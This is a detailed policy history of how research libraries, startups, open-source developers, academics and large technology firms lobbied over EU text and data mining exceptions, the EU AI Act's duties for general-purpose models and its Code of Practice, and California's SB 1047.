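The broadest was EARE's *The European Parliament must improve the Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception* (2018), which went to the Parliament's legal affairs committee on 26 March 2018. Its signatories included the European University Association, the League of European Research Universities, LIBER, BSA and CCIA. EARE signed as well, alongside its own backers BSA and Allied for Startups, so the list did not represent 28 independent organisations. They made four requests:

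- Anyone with lawful access to a work, whether a person or a company, should be able to mine it.
- Contract terms that forbid mining should be unenforceable, as the Commission had proposed.
- Rights holders should not be able to use technical measures to block mining unreasonably.
- Researchers should be able to store their datasets on secure servers, so that others could check the results.

The first request mattered most to companies, but libraries needed it too, because the Commission's original text did not name libraries as beneficiaries. The other three addressed everyday problems in university research. The signatories also cited legal scholars at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, Southampton and Strasbourg, two of whom had given evidence to the committee the month before.

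By November 2018, LIBER had secured much of what it needed, because Parliament had agreed to a mandatory exception for research organisations that now also covered research libraries. Companies and the general public had only an optional exception, which each country could adopt or ignore. LIBER's *Europe Needs A Broad & Mandatory TDM Exception* (2018) therefore dealt mainly with the rights of companies and the public, and ten of its 14 signatories were technology or startup associations. The three academic signatories, LIBER and the two university associations, were now lobbying mainly on their partners' behalf. They still had a stake in the outcome, since a university that mines text or data with a company may fall outside a research-only exception.

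In the next letter, dated 15 January 2019, the signatories asked negotiators to replace "may" with "shall" in the first paragraph of the optional exception, then numbered Article 3a. CREATe's *European research orgs. call for mandatory TDM exception* (2019), a note by a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, lists LIBER, Allied for Startups and the digital rights association Communia among the signatories. The allies repeated the request on 11 February in Allied for Startups' *Open Letter to the trilogue negotiators on a mandatory TDM exception* (2019).

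The phrase "research and innovation ecosystem" linked these letters. EARE's *Securing Europe's leadership in the data economy* (2017) warned that a narrow exception would penalise most of that ecosystem, from students to startups. By November 2018 the signatories were introducing themselves as its representatives, "namely universities, large and small European technology companies, startups and scaleups and libraries". If legislators accept that these groups form one ecosystem, a rule that separates university research from commercial mining seems to harm all of them. Discoveries do move from universities to companies, but a historian mining newspapers she has paid for affects rights holders very differently from a company copying millions of web pages to build a product. The March 2018 signatories claimed that mining caused rights holders no commercial harm, which was easier to believe before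 generative models could produce text and images that compete with the works they learned from.

### What each partner gained

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Copyright Directive, contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including libraries, mine works to which they have lawful access for scientific research. No contract can override it, and researchers may keep their copies to verify results. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, and keep the copies as long as the mining requires, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable, for example through robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should not visit.

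Libraries got a stronger right than companies did, but for a narrower purpose. *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining* (Szkalej, 2025) traces a weakness in that right to the condition of lawful access. A researcher must first obtain access, often by subscription, and the publisher can use the terms of that access to restrict what the exception was supposed to guarantee. Companies got a right, in Article 4, that was missing from the Commission's proposal, though rights holders can opt out of it. A LIBER guide for librarians points out that universities also benefit from Article 4 when they work with companies.

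The documents support a more modest claim than the one on EARE's website, which says that it successfully advocated for the exception. According to CREATe, Therese Comodini Cachia, the first member of Parliament in charge of the file, had already opened the exception to everyone in her draft of March 2017. She left Parliament that June, and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, took over the file. By May 2018 the member states had agreed on an optional version for all users, which EARE (2018) welcomed while objecting to the opt-out. Reed Smith's *Entertainment and Media Guide to AI*, a law firm's summary, credits pressure from the technology sector but places the wider exception only a few weeks before adoption, about ten months too late.

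According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a note for the member states' ambassadors, the Commission itself asked Parliament and the member states to change "may" to "shall", making the exception mandatory, so that the single market would not split into different national rules. The November signatories had used the same argument. The ambassadors discussed the change on 23 November 2018, ten days after LIBER published the signatories' letter, so the letter may have helped, or it may have repeated what the Commission had already decided to ask for. In February 2019 the negotiators agreed to "shall" and kept the opt-out. The allies therefore got the mandatory exception, which the Commission also wanted, but lost on the opt-out, where rights holders had most at stake.

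### From mining to training AI models

The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information. In 2019 most people who used the term meant search, statistics and pattern-finding. Training a generative model also involves copying huge amounts of text and analysing it by computer. Commercial developers cannot use Article 3, so Article 4 became their legal basis for training. The AI Act strengthened the view that Article 4 covers training by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs, a duty that would make little sense otherwise.

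How far the text and data mining exceptions cover AI training remains contested. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court allowed LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, to rely on Germany's version of Article 3 for copying a photographer's picture, even though companies could use the dataset for commercial models. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the exceptions did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

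The alliance objected to the opt-out in 2018. In July 2023, when the Parliament wanted the AI Act to make developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, EARE's *Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) instead cited the opt-out as part of a balance that the EU had already struck. LIBER, SCONUL and UCL's library services signed the paper with BSA and Allied for Startups. In this text, a copyright coalition began to oppose a duty on AI developers. The signatories called transparency a core value, but they argued that the duty had been proposed at the last minute without an impact assessment.

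By 2026 the allies were defending the exceptions themselves. Voss had drafted a parliamentary report on copyright and generative AI, and EARE responded in January with its *Joint statement on the European Parliament's own-initiative report on generative AI*, on behalf of a "broad ecosystem" of researchers, libraries and startups. The signatories asked MEPs to reject any suggestion that the exceptions do not fully cover AI training. They also opposed a rebuttable presumption of use, under which a court would assume that a developer had trained on a work unless the developer proved otherwise.

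In July 2026, while the Commission was reviewing the directive, EARE sent it twelve recommendations. The alliance then had nine members: six library bodies, Microsoft, BSA and Allied for Startups. It wanted the Commission to confirm that the exceptions apply to generative AI, to reject itemised lists of copyrighted training material, and to assess a future exception with "fewer or no restrictions, such as opt-out mechanisms". Several other requests dealt with ordinary library problems. EARE asked for a 72-hour deadline for publishers to remove technical locks, as in Slovenia, and for action on Slovakia, whose version of Article 3 leaves out research organisations.

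EARE argued that universities cannot afford to license training data, and cited reported deals of $250 million over five years between OpenAI and the *Wall Street Journal* and about $25–30 million over three years between OpenAI and the publisher Axel Springer. That is a good argument for a university exception, but an exception for everyone would also exempt companies that can afford such deals, including Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI.

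### Where the European academies drew a line

The European Federation of Academies of Sciences and Humanities (ALLEA), which represents 61 academies in 40 countries, made its own submission to the same review. ALLEA (2026) argued that scientific mining is distinct from training generative AI models and that legislators should judge it on its own merits. It gave the examples of a medical researcher looking for links between biomarkers and disease, a historian mining millions of newspaper pages and an environmental scientist mining climate reports. None of them is building an AI model. ALLEA asked the EU to preserve Article 3 and preferably extend it to independent scholars, citizen scientists and investigative journalists, but did not mention Article 4.

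ALLEA had never belonged to the alliance and had not signed the letters listed above, so it was not breaking with it. EARE says its members settle its positions by consensus, and its six library members were still defending both exceptions together that month. The disagreement still matters because the two bodies are relying on different ways to protect researchers. EARE's approach assumes that an attack on Article 4 will spread to Article 3, so everyone who mines text and data should resist it. ALLEA's approach assumes that the danger comes from the association itself, since legislators angry about generative AI may narrow a rule that historians and biologists need.

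One difficulty with ALLEA's case is that universities train models too. EARE's examples include a language model at Erasmus University Rotterdam and a Finnish project in which two universities and companies are developing speech technology for languages such as Finnish and Sámi. ALLEA itself accepted that AI training may involve some forms of mining. Legislators who wanted to treat research differently would do better to distinguish users by who they are and why they mine, as Articles 3 and 4 already do, than to distinguish mining from training. The libraries could then keep, for their own researchers, everything they first asked for in 2013, however the law treated commercial training.

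### The American version

In the United States, library associations and technology companies share an interest in fair use, a general defence under which courts weigh the purpose of a copy, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Their partnership began with book scanning. Google scanned millions of volumes from university libraries, and the libraries pooled their copies in a digital library called HathiTrust. The Authors Guild sued both. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that HathiTrust's searchable database was fair use, and ruled similarly for Google in 2015. That year, the American Library Association and CCIA were among the founders of Re:Create, a coalition that defends fair use and other limits on copyright. The Library Copyright Alliance, which represents the main American library associations, argued in 2023 that training generative AI on copyrighted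 works is generally fair use.

American libraries would find it harder to do what ALLEA did. European law has one article for researchers, Article 3, and another for everyone else, so an academy can defend the first and keep quiet about the second. American researchers and AI companies both rely on fair use, so a ruling against a company could weaken a precedent that a library depends on, although courts can still treat non-profit uses more favorably. European libraries also won protection from publishers' contracts that forbid mining. Such terms are unenforceable under Article 3, but fair use does not by itself cancel them.

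## How did open-source developers, startups and civil society shape the EU AI Act?

While the copyright alliance was fighting one disclosure clause of the AI Act in July 2023, other coalitions were fighting over whether the Act should bind the developers of general-purpose models at all. These are models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT. The deal of December 2023 gave open-source developers an exemption and kept the duties on most other models light, which suited the European startups that had lobbied against heavier ones. Civil society groups lost the fundamental rights checks they wanted. But the deal still imposed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models, which Google had asked the negotiators to reject.

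### What each group wanted in 2020

The Commission held a public consultation on AI rules from February to June 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) used the answers to compare companies with other respondents. They excluded unidentified senders, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, leaving 505 of the 1,216 responses. Respondents had rated the importance of six concerns about AI, such as discrimination, and six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each set of six ratings and estimated a typical score for each kind of respondent.

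| Respondents | Number | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every group, including companies, wanted mandatory rules. Academic institutions' views were closer to those of campaigners than to those of companies, and the gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Technology firms worried somewhat less about AI than other firms did, but wanted rules about as strict as other firms wanted.

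These scores are limited evidence because respondents chose whether to take part, and a company can call a rule "important" without committing to anything. None of the twelve questions was about general-purpose models, which became the main dispute only later. The consultation still suggests that European academics did not generally want weak rules, so the campaigns that joined researchers with companies must have had a narrower basis.

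### Who should carry the duties?

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It would have placed heavy duties on a firm selling recruitment software but none on the developer of the language model inside it. The Council, which represents the member states, first added general-purpose AI to the text in November 2021. In 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI.

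Whether a model's developer or its users have to test it matters a great deal to small firms. Suppose 200 firms build recruitment software on one language model, and a thorough bias test of the model costs €50,000. If each firm has to run the test, they pay €10 million in total instead of the developer paying €50,000, and they will do it less well because they don't have access to the training data. The firms would still have to test their own products in either case.

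Google, Microsoft and the US government argued in 2022 that the AI Act's duties belonged with the firms that put a model to a particular use. In September the software association BSA circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the new proposals. Allied for Startups signed it, but Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, advised his members not to, because the duties would fall on them if the proposals were rejected.

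In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns (2023) pointed out that Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all sponsored Allied for Startups. The association replied that it forms its positions with its member associations, and that many European startups would have to meet the proposed duties. It also maintains that sponsors have no vote. Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying* reported that three members of the European Parliament had already asked for an investigation of Allied for Startups, another small-business group, SME Connect, as well as CCIA and several large companies. Axel Voss, the member who had steered the copyright reform, defended SME Connect as a forum for discussion that takes no positions.

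The dispute over these associations has continued. LobbyControl (2025), a German watchdog, reports that Allied for Startups had to correct its entry in the EU lobbying register after campaigners complained that it had under-reported its budget. Allied for Startups (2026) later rejected a similar accusation about a planned consumer law and pointed to its published submission, which supported consumer protection.

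The watchdog report *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, by Silva, Vranken and Bank, listed Allied for Startups and other associations that had not disclosed their ties to large companies at EU workshops on competition rules in 2024. CCIA then produced evidence that it had disclosed its ties, and the researchers published a correction, saying that the Commission had given them incomplete records. Their claim about disclosure at those workshops is therefore weak. The sponsorship is not in doubt, but it doesn't show that sponsors dictated the 2022 position. Startups that train their own models had their own reason to sign BSA's letter, while those that only build on other people's models had a reason to refuse.

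In December 2022, the week after ChatGPT came out, the Council adopted a common position that accepted the idea of duties on general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the details later.

### Scholars, and the Parliament's answer to ChatGPT

In April 2023 more than 50 researchers and organisations signed a statement drafted by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group. The signatories included Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. They argued that the Act should cover general-purpose models throughout their development as well as in use, and that developers should not escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Developers choose a model's data and design before anyone uses it, so rules that covered only its use would come too late to affect those choices.

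The Parliament adopted much of this approach in June 2023. Its new Article 28b covered "foundation models", a term that researchers at Stanford had coined two years earlier. Developers would have had to involve independent experts, run a quality management system, keep documentation for ten years, and show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

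Scholars had supplied the term and many of the arguments, but they had few meetings with officials. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of the Parliament recorded 277 meetings, two-thirds of them with industry. That total is a minimum because most members are not required to report their meetings. These counts measure access rather than influence, and the Parliament voted for Article 28b after months of such lobbying.

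### The open-source developers' paper

The Parliament had exempted free and open-source AI components from most of the Act, but then added a sentence excluding foundation models. In July 2023, EleutherAI and five partners responded with a joint position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer group, trains open language models. Its partners were GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site; Hugging Face, which hosts open models; Creative Commons, which writes open licences; LAION, a dataset non-profit; and Open Future, a think tank. No university signed, though the paper argued throughout on behalf of academic research.

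The letter argued that open science makes AI safer, because outsiders can find faults that a closed developer would miss or hide. Its example was Lensa, an app that turned women's photographs into sexualised pictures. A reporter could trace this to particular images in the training data only because LAION had published the dataset. The letter also argued that open models let small European firms and researchers compete with American companies, because adapting a released model is much cheaper than training one from scratch.

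They then showed which duties in Article 28b volunteers could not meet:

- A quality management system presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law.
- Hiring independent auditors costs money, and anyone can already examine an open model.
- Only the owner of a computing cluster can measure how much energy a training run uses, and open projects usually borrow their clusters.
- A loose group of volunteers may have nobody to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI had no legal existence for almost its first three.

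They asked the EU to define "AI components" and to state that sharing open components in a public repository does not trigger the Act. They also wanted open-source developers to have a voice in the new AI Office and researchers to be allowed to test systems in real-world conditions. Finally, they proposed two tiers of duties for foundation models. All models would have to meet baseline requirements on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment, and only those that are sold commercially or pass a threshold would face heavier duties.

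GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* presented the same case to programmers, warning that the Act might treat open projects as commercial products. GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, had an overlapping interest and was asking member states that summer to remove the reference to independent experts from Article 28b. But the six signatories disagreed with Microsoft on copyright. They included a summary of copyrighted training data in the baseline that every developer should meet, while Microsoft, Google and Meta all wanted that requirement removed. They also called several of the duties the Parliament proposed justified.

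### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

European startups with models to sell ran a separate campaign. After the Parliament's vote, about 150 European companies signed an open letter warning of disproportionate compliance costs and a widening productivity gap with the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, helped initiate the letter. He now advised Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring. In 2022, while still in government, he had said Europe needed more regulation even if that meant departing from American rules.

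Mistral had remarkable access to policymakers for a company with 22 employees. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department within about two months of the company's founding, and President Emmanuel Macron invited the company to dinner. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the startup Dust, wrote that he had said something one week and heard the state announce it the next. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued that the Act should regulate applications but not models.

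In November, France, Germany and Italy told the other member states that they opposed binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper proposed codes of conduct instead. Developers would have published "model cards" describing what their models could do and how they had tested them, and would have faced no penalties at first. By then, the Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting over the three governments' opposition. Academics who wanted binding rules replied that foundation models should themselves be regulated because they could easily be adapted to every area of life, including healthcare.

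After 36 hours of talks in December, the two sides settled. They dropped most of the duties in Article 28b, including the fundamental rights checks. They kept transparency duties for all general-purpose models and safety duties for models above a compute threshold, which only GPT-4 met at the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder was also content.

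Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha made the decisive difference. The order of events is consistent with this, as is the German government's use of Aleph Alpha's argument. But Google and Microsoft were making the same argument before Mistral existed, and the Council had already postponed duties on general-purpose AI in 2022. Governments also had their own motives. A German ministry memo of April 2023 recommended becoming more visible in AI because the press was covering it so widely. The startups probably mattered most by making an existing argument sound European, since a French or German minister can defend protecting a national champion more easily than sparing Google.

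The argument for protecting Mistral as an independent European rival lost some of its force in February 2024, when the company announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. Mistral would have gained from lighter rules with or without a partner, so the overlap does not show that Microsoft directed the campaign. But ministers who thought they were protecting an independent company lacked a relevant fact.

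### What a developer must now do

A developer has to settle three points to know its duties under the Act.

1. Is the model general-purpose? The Commission's guidelines of 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video.
2. Is it open? The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and use. Under the guidelines, a licence restricted to research does not qualify. Neither does one that makes very large users ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does. Charging for the model also ends the exemption.
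3. Did training take more than 10^25 operations? If so, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a smaller model.

| Duty | Closed model up to 10^25 | Open model up to 10^25 | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
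| Inform firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by simulated attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

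The exemption therefore removes only two documentation duties. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns developers that it does not free them from all obligations, and that open models with systemic risk get no exemption. Because nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, legislators had little reason to ask less of the most capable open models. Whether these duties discourage companies from releasing such models is a separate question.

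A rough calculation shows who benefits. Training takes about six operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. BLOOM, an open model that more than 1,200 researchers worked on using a French public supercomputer, has 176 billion parameters and read about 366 billion tokens:

6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23

That is about a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. So the exemption covers the kind of project that the July 2023 signatories described, but not Meta, the largest company that was giving its models away.

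The six signatories got most of what they asked for. The Act has two tiers of rules for foundation models, separated by a threshold, and its preamble describes open components and protects developers who only share them in public repositories. The EU also created an AI Office and an advisory forum. The signatories did not get the Act's research exemption extended to testing in real-world conditions. It is harder to judge how much influence the paper itself had, because the Parliament's June text already protected open components and other negotiators were also considering tiers. Its influence is clearest on foundation models, where the Parliament had denied open developers any exemption and the final Act gave them one.

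### Professors as drafters

The Act sets out the safety duties in a few lines, so the Commission had a Code of Practice drafted to explain how developers can meet them. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that thirteen independent experts led the drafting from autumn 2024. Most were academics, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, chaired the group on reducing technical risk. These scholars, whose names were public, wrote the text and so had far more influence than the signatories of any letter.

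About a thousand participants contributed to the Code of Practice, but not on equal terms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* objected that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while some 350 other organisations had much less access. There is a practical case for separate workshops, since only the developers know how they test their models, but the workshops also let these companies comment in detail on their own duties. The US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

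Former negotiators of the Act complained that the third draft of the code, from March 2025, had heavily diluted the tests for risks to society and fundamental rights by making several of them optional. They blamed pressure from American companies and the Trump administration (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). Two days later, associations of publishers, film producers, record companies and journalists said that no code would be better than this one. Their main complaints were that the draft treated only robots.txt as a binding way to opt out of training and no longer required developers to disclose how they handle rights holders' requests (Meyer, 2025, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*). The Commission replied that the draft was a compromise.

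The final Code of July 2025 partly reversed the earlier changes. Developers of models with systemic risk must consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they list risks. They must always carry out a full analysis of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. With some exceptions, they must also bring in independent outside evaluators, although Microsoft had tried to remove independent experts from the law two years earlier. Most large developers signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

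Groups concerned with catastrophic risk thus did better than groups concerned with discrimination and surveillance, both in the 2023 deal and in the Code. This may be because rules that cover a few weapons and cyber risks, and apply to a few developers, impose costs on fewer firms. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had predicted the outcome, gave a less likely explanation, arguing that companies liked to talk about existential risk because it distracted from present harms. But the companies also resisted the duties that dealt with extreme risks, and Google wanted to remove the whole upper tier.

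### The campaign for a pause

With the general-purpose duties due to start on 2 August 2025, startups including Synthesia, Lovable and Voi published an open letter asking the EU to pause the Act's implementation. A few days later, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies that the venture capital firm General Catalyst had assembled, published its own letter asking for a two-year delay. According to BeBeez, its signatories included the founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs as well as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. In March, the *S9 Declaration* (2025), from the S9+ group of startup associations, had already asked for a "balanced regulatory framework" that supports AI innovation.

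The duties for general-purpose AI models started on time. In October the Commission still denied planning to pause the Act's rollout, but Euronews (2025) reported that its coming simplification package might ease the burden on companies. The same article cited a watchdog's finding that ten large technology companies and associations were spending €49 million on lobbying in Brussels, up from €40 million two years earlier.

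The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus package in November 2025, after more than a hundred civil society organisations and trade unions had written to oppose it. In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a comparison that found close matches between its articles and the positions of large technology companies (summarised in Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, 2026). The matches suggest that these companies influenced the package, but European manufacturers and several governments wanted many of the same changes, so the comparison cannot show whose request the Commission was granting.

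The legal scholar Raposo disagrees with the campaigners. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that the changes the Parliament adopted in June 2026 are "more cosmetic than real". She thinks they only gave the EU more time.

The amended law gives most developers and users of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. It also simplifies the duties of smaller organisations and bans AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. The delay did not apply to general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to enforce their developers' duties on 2 August 2026, as originally planned, and models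 on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In June 2026 seven of Europe's largest technology companies, which still wanted more deregulation, formed a standing group to press for it to happen faster. The group, the European Tech Creators, has direct access to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, according to Creative Collaboration's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (2026). The companies have time to seek further changes to the Act because it takes full effect only in 2028.

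## Why were AI researchers on both sides of California's SB 1047?

Two months after European negotiators agreed to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 to impose similar duties in California. The academics who had spoken up in Brussels mostly supported such duties, but academics were divided over SB 1047. Professors at the University of California, Berkeley, are listed first on both the main academic letter supporting the bill and a 228-name letter asking Governor Newsom to veto it.

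AI researchers disagreed partly about evidence, such as how soon a model might help someone build a weapon and whether anyone could test for that. They also disagreed about whether a company should be liable for what other people do with a model it has given away. But some of the objections that legislators repeated most often were based on misreadings of the bill.

### What the bill required, and of whom

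SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The thresholds were lower for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually for a new purpose. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new one if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told TIME that no model existing in mid-2024 was large enough for the bill to apply.

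The dollar threshold would have loosened the law as computing prices fell. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a state agency could change the computing thresholds after 2027 but not the dollar thresholds. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million and prices then fall by 30% a year. Two years later, the same training run would cost 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = $49 million, so a developer could use about twice as many operations before the law applied.

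In the version the legislature passed, developers of covered models had to:

- Secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, all before training began.
- Assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not release the model, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech explains.
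- Publish the protocol and give the attorney general an unredacted copy.
- Hire an outside auditor every year.
- Protect whistleblowers.

A critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime that the model committed largely by itself. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* pointed out that, to hold a developer liable, a victim would have to show that it had not taken reasonable care and that a search engine or a weaker model would not have served the attacker equally well. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to the size of the penalties, which were 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the cost threshold.

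### The two coalitions

Investors led the opposition. Andreessen Horowitz, which had holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, used a website to urge Californians to write to the legislature. The startup investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that vague language could "kill California tech". Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation, and Google wrote that it would make California one of the least favourable places in the world to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The AI Alliance came out against the bill in May. The state and national chambers of commerce, other trade groups and free-market think tanks also wrote letters opposing it.

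Researchers who opposed the bill included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Yann LeCun, and Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a joint statement against it, as did postdoctoral researchers and students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement against it. Fortune (2024) noted a possible complication, since Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and might run against her daughter.

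Three non-profits sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their best-known academic allies were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (7 August 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology".

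The two largest letters were signed by very different groups. About 80 people signed the academics' letter supporting the bill. All of them listed a university post or place of study, and more than half were students or postdoctoral researchers. Of the 228 entries on *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, only about 20 listed a university. Most of the rest were founders, investors, engineers and think-tank staff. Nine entries came from one startup, Kindo, and three of its executives appear twice. The first three names are Berkeley professors, so a reader who saw only the top of the list would have taken it for an academic letter.

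### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although Chun and colleagues list it among the bill's supporters. It headed its letter of 21 August "OPPOSE" and wrote that it was joining others "in respectfully opposing SB 1047" (OpenAI, 2024). It mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are matters of national security and state laws would form a patchwork.

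Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though OpenAI did object to a state board and the state's attorney general overseeing weapons risks. It objected because they were state bodies, not because of the duties the bill gave them.

Anthropic changed its position as the bill changed. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought such regulation was premature. In July the company offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The letter did not ask him to sign the bill, so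 Anthropic was at most a cautious and late supporter.

### The academic objections and the bill's text

Li (2024) made the most widely read academic case against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, arguing that it required a "kill switch" in every model over the threshold and that programmers would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might delete. Her argument had some basis in the spring version, which extended the shutdown duty to all models derived from the original. By the time she wrote, Wiener had changed the bill to exempt original developers once a model left their control. Bengio (2024) replied by pointing to this exemption in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*.

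Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers still argued that the bill's restriction of the duty to models "in the control of the developer" applied only to derivatives, not to the original model. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener's amendments restricted key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". The lawyers' criticism of the drafting was fair, but the bill never gave anyone a way to delete a model from a student's computer.

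The bill would still have made it legally riskier to release the weights of a covered model, because the developer would have remained responsible for every version that others modified cheaply. Meta said developers would therefore release fewer models. According to Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thought the burden on open-source companies remained significant even after the amendments.

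The bill's academic supporters, many of whom worked with open-weight models every day, agreed that liability would lead developers to withhold some model weights. They wrote that this would happen where the risks were real and unreasonable, much as researchers in other fields sometimes hold back dangerous work. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how often a release would be too dangerous and who should decide. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who wanted a veto, told Newsom that the bill would kill the development of open models, which safety research needs. Bengio saw the harm that released models had already done, such as the mass production of child abuse images, as a reason to act before more capable ones came out.

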